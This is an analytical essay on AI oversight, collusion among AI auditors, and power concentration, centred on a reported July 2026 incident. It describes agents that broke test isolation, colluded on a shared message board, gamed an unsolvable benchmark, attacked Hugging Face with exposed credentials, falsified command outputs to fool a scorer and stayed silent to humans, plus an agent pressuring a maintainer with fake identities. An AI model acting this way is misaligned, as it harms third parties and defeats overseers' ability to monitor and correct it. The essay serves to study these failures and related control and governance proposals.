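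They also disagreed about rivalry. Suppose two AI auditors each want control of the same resources, and control is worth 1 to either of them. If both keep quiet about a plot that is sure to succeed, each has an even chance of ending up in control, so silence is worth 0.5 to each. If one of them exposes the plot and people switch both off, each gets nothing. Rivals therefore have reason to collude. If each auditor also counted the other's victory as a loss of 1, silence would be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, no more than exposing the plot. Yudkowsky doubted that developers had enough control over an AI's goals to make two systems' goals so exactly opposed.

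An operator could instead change the payoffs by rewarding an auditor that reports the plot. A reward worth more than 0.5 to the auditor would be enough here, or more than 0.2 if the plot had only a 40% chance of success. This takes much less control over the auditors' goals, but the auditor has to believe that people will deliver the promised reward.

Copies are a harder case, since a copy may have no reason to betray another. Drexler would treat several copies as a single source of information and use different systems as critics. He would also limit communication among copies, deny them a shared clock so that they could not coordinate the timing of their actions, and rerun them from saved states to see whether their answers changed. The studies of shared errors make it less clear which systems count as different, but they do not measure willingness to collude. Two models could make the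 same grammar mistakes and have different goals.

Shared dispositions would weaken Drexler's reliance on having many critics, just as shared blind spots would. If each of ten critics has a 70% chance of staying silent about a plot and they decide independently, all ten stay silent, letting the plot succeed, only 2.8% of the time. But if a common cause silences all ten in 20% of cases, they decide independently in the rest, and each one's overall chance of silence is still 70%, the plot succeeds about 21% of the time.

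A reader who doubted that larger groups are safer pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that informers make large human conspiracies difficult. They can both be right, because a coup needs only enough supporters to win, while a plot to get a plan past ten critics who can each stop it needs all ten to cooperate. Adding critics therefore protects people only if the operator preserves each critic's power to stop the plan.

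Yudkowsky's remaining worry was that critics would have to learn to reason about minds, adversaries and lies to detect deception by other AIs. He would rather build a system that reasons only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to reason about minds. That design would give up much of the benefit of AI oversight, because a critic that cannot reason about deception will be poor at detecting it.

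### Conditions that conflict with other safeguards

Drexler had in mind systems that answer questions one job at a time, with no memory of earlier jobs. Agents that trade for months are further from those conditions. The lasting identities and transaction records in the DeepMind proposal are meant to make cheats easier to punish, but they also let colluders recognise each other and retaliate against a member that stops colluding. Operators could give overseers the full records and show traders only what they need for the next deal.

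Removing the auditors' memory has a similar drawback. An auditor that reviews each of the buyer's dozen small orders with no memory of the others will approve all twelve. The firm could have a simple program total the orders by supplier and use auditors without memory for the rest. But a buyer would evade those totals if it spread its purchases over several suppliers and months, and the firm would need an auditor with memory to catch it.

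## What agents did when they broke their isolation in July 2026

Drexler's advice to limit communication among AI systems works only if operators can keep them apart. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a security test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

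OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside account based on the agents' messages and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

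### Tasks that nobody could solve

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and according to the instructions, any other method would fail. The test's designers mistakenly included some flaws that can't be used this way. OpenAI ran 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

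Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They all had access to a shared store of software packages, and on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another there. By 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

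### Why agents that had the answers attacked another company

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to inspect their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI hadn't set it up, so the computed answers would have earned full marks.

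The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping that data stored there would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that other people had left exposed online. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in. They eventually ran commands on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

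OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. For about 60, the main motive was to learn about the scorer. An AI system assigned these motives, and the investigators did not check them closely. Still, Wijk and colleagues' account explains better than OpenAI's why agents that could already compute the answers kept going.

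The threat of disqualification was a poor deterrent for the agents. An agent with an impossible task fails if it obeys, so it loses nothing by cheating and getting caught, which means S is zero in the compliance condition. Credit for reporting a broken task would have given agents a reason to report it honestly. If passing is worth 100 and the scorer catches nine cheats in ten, cheating is worth 10 on average, so a credit of 11 would make honest reporting worth more than cheating. Someone would still have to check the reports, because agents would also have an incentive to call hard tasks broken.

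### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger computing budget. This successor split the work into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the successor. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, assigning participants to different parts of it.

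The agents also developed rules. Each piece of shared equipment had an owner, and an agent could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop others from interfering. After a case of mistaken identity, 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically. These rules often worked without formal penalties, but some agents ignored holds, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

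Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Coordinators recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to keep their promises. One recruit hesitated to throw away its remaining budget, then decided that the information would be worth more to the others. The investigators saw little free-riding, whereas reasoning models in the laboratory games tended to let others make the sacrifices that cooperation required. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate, which may explain part of the difference. Many volunteers also believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

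### What they knew and whom they told

Agents often stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to join, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, one vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the agent dropped it.

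Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which alerted one. One thought it was not its job to report exposed credentials, and another saw no user to notify. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

If the 1,200 agents had decided independently, and each had even a 0.5% chance of telling a human, at least one would almost certainly have done so. None did, which suggests that they shared a disposition to stay silent, that they all had nowhere to report, or both.

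The agents also falsified records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent appeared to run one command while a hidden process ran another or supplied a false result. The examples the investigators found were small tests. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, and they reasoned very little about how to deceive people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts they read. Both could be true, since a log can accurately record a false output. The investigators found no agent that had managed to erase its past actions, but could not rule it out.

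### Who discovered the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May, an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the weaknesses it had identified and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know how significant the agents' communication was.

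Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems prompted a new investigation. The following day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

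The victim therefore discovered the attack before the developer recognised its own agents' part in it. This was a useful outside check, but it came after the agents had taken private data. It also did not cause the first slowdown, which came early on 12 July when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time for reasons the investigators could not establish.

In June, OpenAI had noticed the agents' breach and decided not to act. Its staff could have ended the test, but they misjudged how serious the problem was. This differs from the enforcement failure Yudkowsky expects, in which agents outwit or overpower the enforcer.

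### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not question the research model and had to ask OpenAI for data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts available on their second visit covered about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set covered a little over 90%, which they checked by tracing 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them.

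The investigators had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what happened after 13 July. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in after future incidents, and that this concern affected some of their decisions about the report.

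The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators caught no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident that they would have. Their counts of messages are therefore more reliable than their conclusions about motives and honesty.

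### The alignment-first reading

The incident shows that isolation gives little protection when many capable agents look for a way out. Suppose a barrier stops 9,999 attempts in 10,000. If 10,000 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Once agents can communicate, one agent's success can let all of them out. Clearing the agents' memories would not have solved this, because the message board preserved what they had learned.

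The incident also gives less reason to hope that a market can govern agents by monitoring their dealings. OpenAI had access to the agents' messages, but the agents falsified outputs, so a record of their actions can mislead. They were loyal to the group, and when they believed an enforcer was watching, hundreds of them worked on ways to defeat it.

Much of this behaviour originated in training. OpenAI found that an agent had once broken into where a reference program was stored, copied the program and received a reward for the result. Such probing became more common over one of the research model's training runs. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Better training might have prevented the attack even with the same weak barriers.

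The incident is weaker evidence for the prediction that misaligned agents will behave well until they can win. These agents wrote down their intentions and left behind a huge number of messages. A patient agent would be harder to catch, but neither account shows that these agents were pursuing a hidden long-term plan.

### The institution-first reading

OpenAI's test lacked most of what institution-first writers recommend. Nearly all the agents shared one model, and all of them were trying to pass the same test. Under the instructions, agents that cheated would fail, but nobody checked for cheating, and an agent with an impossible task would fail anyway if it didn't cheat. The reports describe no reward for exposing a plot, and agents that considered reporting one saw no easy way to do it. Drexler wanted any single critic to be able to stop a plan, but the agent that refused to join this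 attack could not stop the others.

Some of the missing protections may have been fairly easy to add. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software it uses for public products could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team over a day before the breach. These are the company's own findings, some of them preliminary, and were made when it already knew what to look for. The monitoring also depends on agents continuing to reveal their plans in their reasoning.

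If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than another barrier would, provided that staff follow it even when a pause is expensive.

The evidence fits both readings, because the incident tested isolation much more thoroughly than it tested institutions. It is a good reason to distrust arrangements that rely on keeping similar agents apart, but it doesn't show whether the same agents would have attacked Hugging Face if some of them could have earned more by exposing the plan.

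### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay published after the investigation. Six months earlier, publicly known cheating had typically involved a single agent altering a test or opening an answer file. Compared with those cases, she wrote, the July incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought that within about six months, leading agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could draw in newer models and compromise the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

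Her "halfway" is an impression, not based on any scale. However, one step has a partial precedent. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package store. OpenAI does not suggest that the earlier agents left it for them on purpose.

One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" was the wrong description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. The distinction matters for predicting whether agents would seek power when no task called for it, but Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage either way.

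### A similar result from another laboratory

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month, during a cybersecurity evaluation it ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, again without some of its safeguards, took the other two. The problem therefore extends beyond OpenAI's research model and beyond agents that find one another.

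In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities and pressured a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The attempt failed, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Scientific American reported that the incident was more severe than AISI had anticipated. In a technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

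Here the agent had to get past an institution as well as a technical barrier, because its code needed approval from a maintainer who had no part in the test. The safeguard worked, but one failed attempt is little evidence of how it would hold up against many attempts or a more persuasive agent. The verified identities in the DeepMind proposal would have made the fake accounts harder to create, though the agent could still have tried to persuade the maintainer under its own name.

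## Whether power stays divided and who would run the institutions

The maintainer in AISI's test could refuse the agent's code because the agent had no way to overrule him. Courts and regulators need the same advantage on a larger scale, because an institution lasts only while no coalition that would gain from ending it can defeat everyone else. The argument from property as a focal point concerns whether AI systems would gain by robbing people. Even if they would, people could still be safe, provided the systems would lose the fight.

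Suppose governments hold 45% of the power that would decide a conflict, including their police and soldiers, and four AI systems hold 20%, 15%, 10% and 10%. Any three of the systems would lose to the governments and the fourth system, so a plot against the institution needs all four. If the governments' share falls to 20% and the systems' shares grow in proportion, the two strongest systems together hold 51% and can win without the others, and their smaller plot is also easier to hide.

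### How a lead or a shared model could end the balance

A single system could violate the coalition condition without allies if it got far enough ahead. If every developer's strength doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead of all the others, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as strong as each of them. The others can defeat it only if they act together and there are more than 2^(L/D) of them.

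| Leader's lead | Strength doubles every | Leader's strength relative to one follower | Followers needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 1.3 times | 2 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times | 3 |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 times | 5 |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 times | 17 |

Money, weapons and surprise also decide conflicts, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show that the same four-month lead could be harmless or decisive, depending on how fast AI improves.

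Power could become concentrated even if no firm pulls ahead, because many firms may use copies of the same model. If 60 of 100 equally strong firms run their agents on one model, each firm has only 1% of the power, but a hidden goal in that model could lead agents with 60% of the power to act together. Anyone checking whether power is divided should therefore look at which models the agents run on as well as who owns them.

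### How close the competitors are

So far, no AI developer has publicly kept a lasting lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into a single capability index. The lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about four months. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the top score.

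However, a company's unreleased models may be further ahead. Nearly all the agents in the July incident ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. There are also few competitors to counterbalance a leader. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with a parallel effort in China. That many competitors could probably contain a leader twice as strong as each of them, but not one sixteen times as strong.

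The lead could grow quickly if AI systems took over improving AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require AI to do half the work instantly. But AI's share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, so the finding about pace could soon be out of date.

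### Capture of the enforcer

Even if power stays divided, somebody has to keep the registry, hold the stakes and judge disputes. Capture happens when those an enforcer should restrain take control of it. The enforcer's strength then moves from one side to the other, which changes the gap between them by twice that strength. In the earlier example, suppose the strongest AI system gains control of a police force worth 10 points. It now has 30% and the governments have 35%, so a plot needs three systems instead of four.

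Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal carries this risk. Their market needs some central machinery, and a company or a group of agents that seized it could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons, for example by revoking rivals' identities. Spreading control more widely would make both capture and enforcement harder. They call for governors who "remain accountable and incorruptible", but don't settle how to find or keep them.

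It also recommends several independent overseers and suggests "regulatory markets" in which licensed auditors and insurers compete to check compliance with public safety goals. Competition could make the auditors efficient, but it could also make them lenient if the companies they inspect choose and pay them.

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year and would normally keep it for four more years. If an unfavourable report carries a 60% chance of dismissal, honesty costs the auditor $2.4 million on average. If the auditor would lose a licence worth $10 million when caught hiding a problem, it gains on average by hiding one whenever the chance of being caught is below 24%. A regulator could remove most of this temptation by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, but the regulator would then be a more valuable target for capture than the auditor.

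### Separating the powers of agents

Ruan would divide authority among agents much as constitutions divide it among a legislature, an executive and courts. Smart contracts would set the limits of each job in advance, and the working agents would run inside sealed hardware that produces a signed record of their actions. Independent verifiers would check the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, and they could refer disputes to a judicial body. To prevent capture, overseers would belong to different institutions from the agents they oversee.

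In the manufacturer's case, the buyer could no longer set its own spending limit or approve its own orders, which would stop some simple abuses. But Ruan's main example, the settlement of securities trades between countries, is a design exercise, so it doesn't show how well the scheme would withstand capable agents.

Separate offices divide power only if the agents in them are willing to refuse one another, and three copies of one misaligned model would have little reason to. Agents could also undo the division if they were able to buy votes in the judicial body. Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and accumulated wealth 234% faster than honest ones. If wealth decided cases, those agents would gain influence because they cheated. Ruan acknowledges that more work is needed on when all participants would accept such a body's rulings.

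### Institutions that no longer need people

An institution could also stop serving people without being captured. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and markets serve people partly because they need people. People visibly influence institutions by voting, striking and boycotting. The authors think institutions' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers matters more, but is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

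They use coffee as an example. Farmers, shippers and baristas mostly work for their own benefit, yet anyone in a rich country can buy a cup. The supply chain serves customers because they have money, and most customers earn that money by working. Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, by default that money no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

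Governments depend on people in a similar way. Suppose a school costs a government 10 and raises its pupils' later output by 50. With a 30% tax, the government gets back 15, so even a selfish ruler would build the school. If machines do most of the valuable work and schooling adds only 20 to output, the government gets back 6, so it will build the school only if voters insist or its leaders care about the pupils. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens' taxes less.

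Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and governments have to avoid antagonising the population they recruit from. An automated force would remove this restraint unless its designers built in some equivalent. In the coalition example, the governments' share of power came partly from the cooperation of soldiers and police. As machines replace them, fewer conspirators are needed to defeat those who remain.

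All of this can happen without any agent breaking a rule or going against what its user wants. A company that keeps human buyers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a ministry that drafts laws with AI may work faster than one that refuses. Each decision can be legal, so an enforcer would have no breach to detect, and raising p or S in the compliance condition would not help.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that although governments can correct markets, and public opinion can correct governments, influence can also run the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth to influence both governments and popular attitudes. Attempts at correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost their wages, people can still buy goods, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them.

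They suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They also suggest limiting AI ownership of assets, which conflicts directly with the case for AI property rights. They expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A country that restricts AI on its own may also lose influence to countries that don't. They think aligning individual AI systems would not be enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome.

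### Replies to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group holding power. People who lose their wages could still own shares and have AI systems invest for them. Governments could take more than half of what AI systems earned. The few dozen people in charge of leading states and companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. The essay's guess is that, if the alignment problem is solved, all humans losing power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

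This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it does little to reassure people without shares. The essay accepts that citizens may lose their influence when states no longer need their work. On the institution-first view, that would already be a serious failure, because a few dozen people would have much less reason to obey the courts everyone else relies on.

Ownership may also provide less security once wages are gone. People who lose their savings today can usually go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on investments needs the state to protect them every year. Defenders of the gradual account add that formal authority can outlast real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, though he has little say in how the government spends it. Critics answer that violence helped strip kings of their power. Charles I was executed, and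 later monarchs made concessions with that example in mind. The history of monarchy therefore supports the prospect of a violent transfer of power at least as well as a gradual one.

Another objection is that people can respond as the problem develops. A gradual loss of influence would give them years to study it, with help from AI systems far better at research than they are. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but people would have to act while their votes and work still gave them influence. Measuring that influence early would be useful even to someone who thinks the danger is small.

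*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes the version its author finds more plausible. About twenty leading companies compete across several countries, and their AI systems are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. People prefer AI advisers that play down what humanity is losing, and those who object run fewer AI companies and slowly lose influence. The harm in this scenario comes from competition. Divided power prevents any one system from taking over, but it also makes it harder for everyone to stop competing.

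Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in their account only make matters worse, whereas people have historically organised against technologies and changed how others used them. Such resistance could preserve human influence, but it could also cause a crisis. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, perhaps before the technology arrives. He compares these expectations to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they think it will fail. A court or a currency could collapse in the same way if enough people expected AI to make it worthless.

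### Laws and audits at the end of 2026

Agents in late 2026 mostly use the open internet, not the gated market that the 2025 proposal calls for. They also meet there, for example on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. Ruan reports that Moltbook attracted more than 770,000 registrations, with about 90,000 agents active during a three-week study. Nobody requires these agents to post a stake before they deal with one another.

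In the United States, the main commitment is an accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, its terms are norms, because a company that ignores them faces no legal sanction. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

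The accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date. Among other things, the controls should ensure that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in July.

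Who may do the auditing remains unclear. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define an auditor's qualifications or independence, or set rules for conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or leave the main risks out of the assessment. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but her objection fits the incentives described above. An Illinois law provides for audits, but they don't begin until 2028.

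An executive order that Trump signed in 2026 also gave the federal government a role in reviewing the most capable models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for each review, but the final order allows 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* quotes an adviser's account that Trump delayed signing after the industry objected. The shorter review shows that companies can influence an enforcer before it starts work, but it does not prove capture, and companies are entitled to argue against a rule.

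The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

For a large company, the fine alone may be a weak deterrent. A developer that saves money by skipping safety work usually keeps the saving, so the compliance condition that applies is G < pS. If one breach in ten leads to a fine of 3% of annual turnover, the fine deters skipping safety work only when the saving is below 0.3% of turnover. Losing access to the European market could cost much more, so the Commission's power to restrict a model may deter companies more than the fine does, if they believe it would use that power.

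Even this regulator has trouble detecting incidents. Developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission has asked both companies how many incidents occurred and which affected Europe.

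Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act applies to these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The act exempts research, and the July agents were taking part in a test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission may treat the incidents as failures to assess the risks of internal research. The Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, but a spokesperson said that it had so far sent only requests for information. Formal proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.
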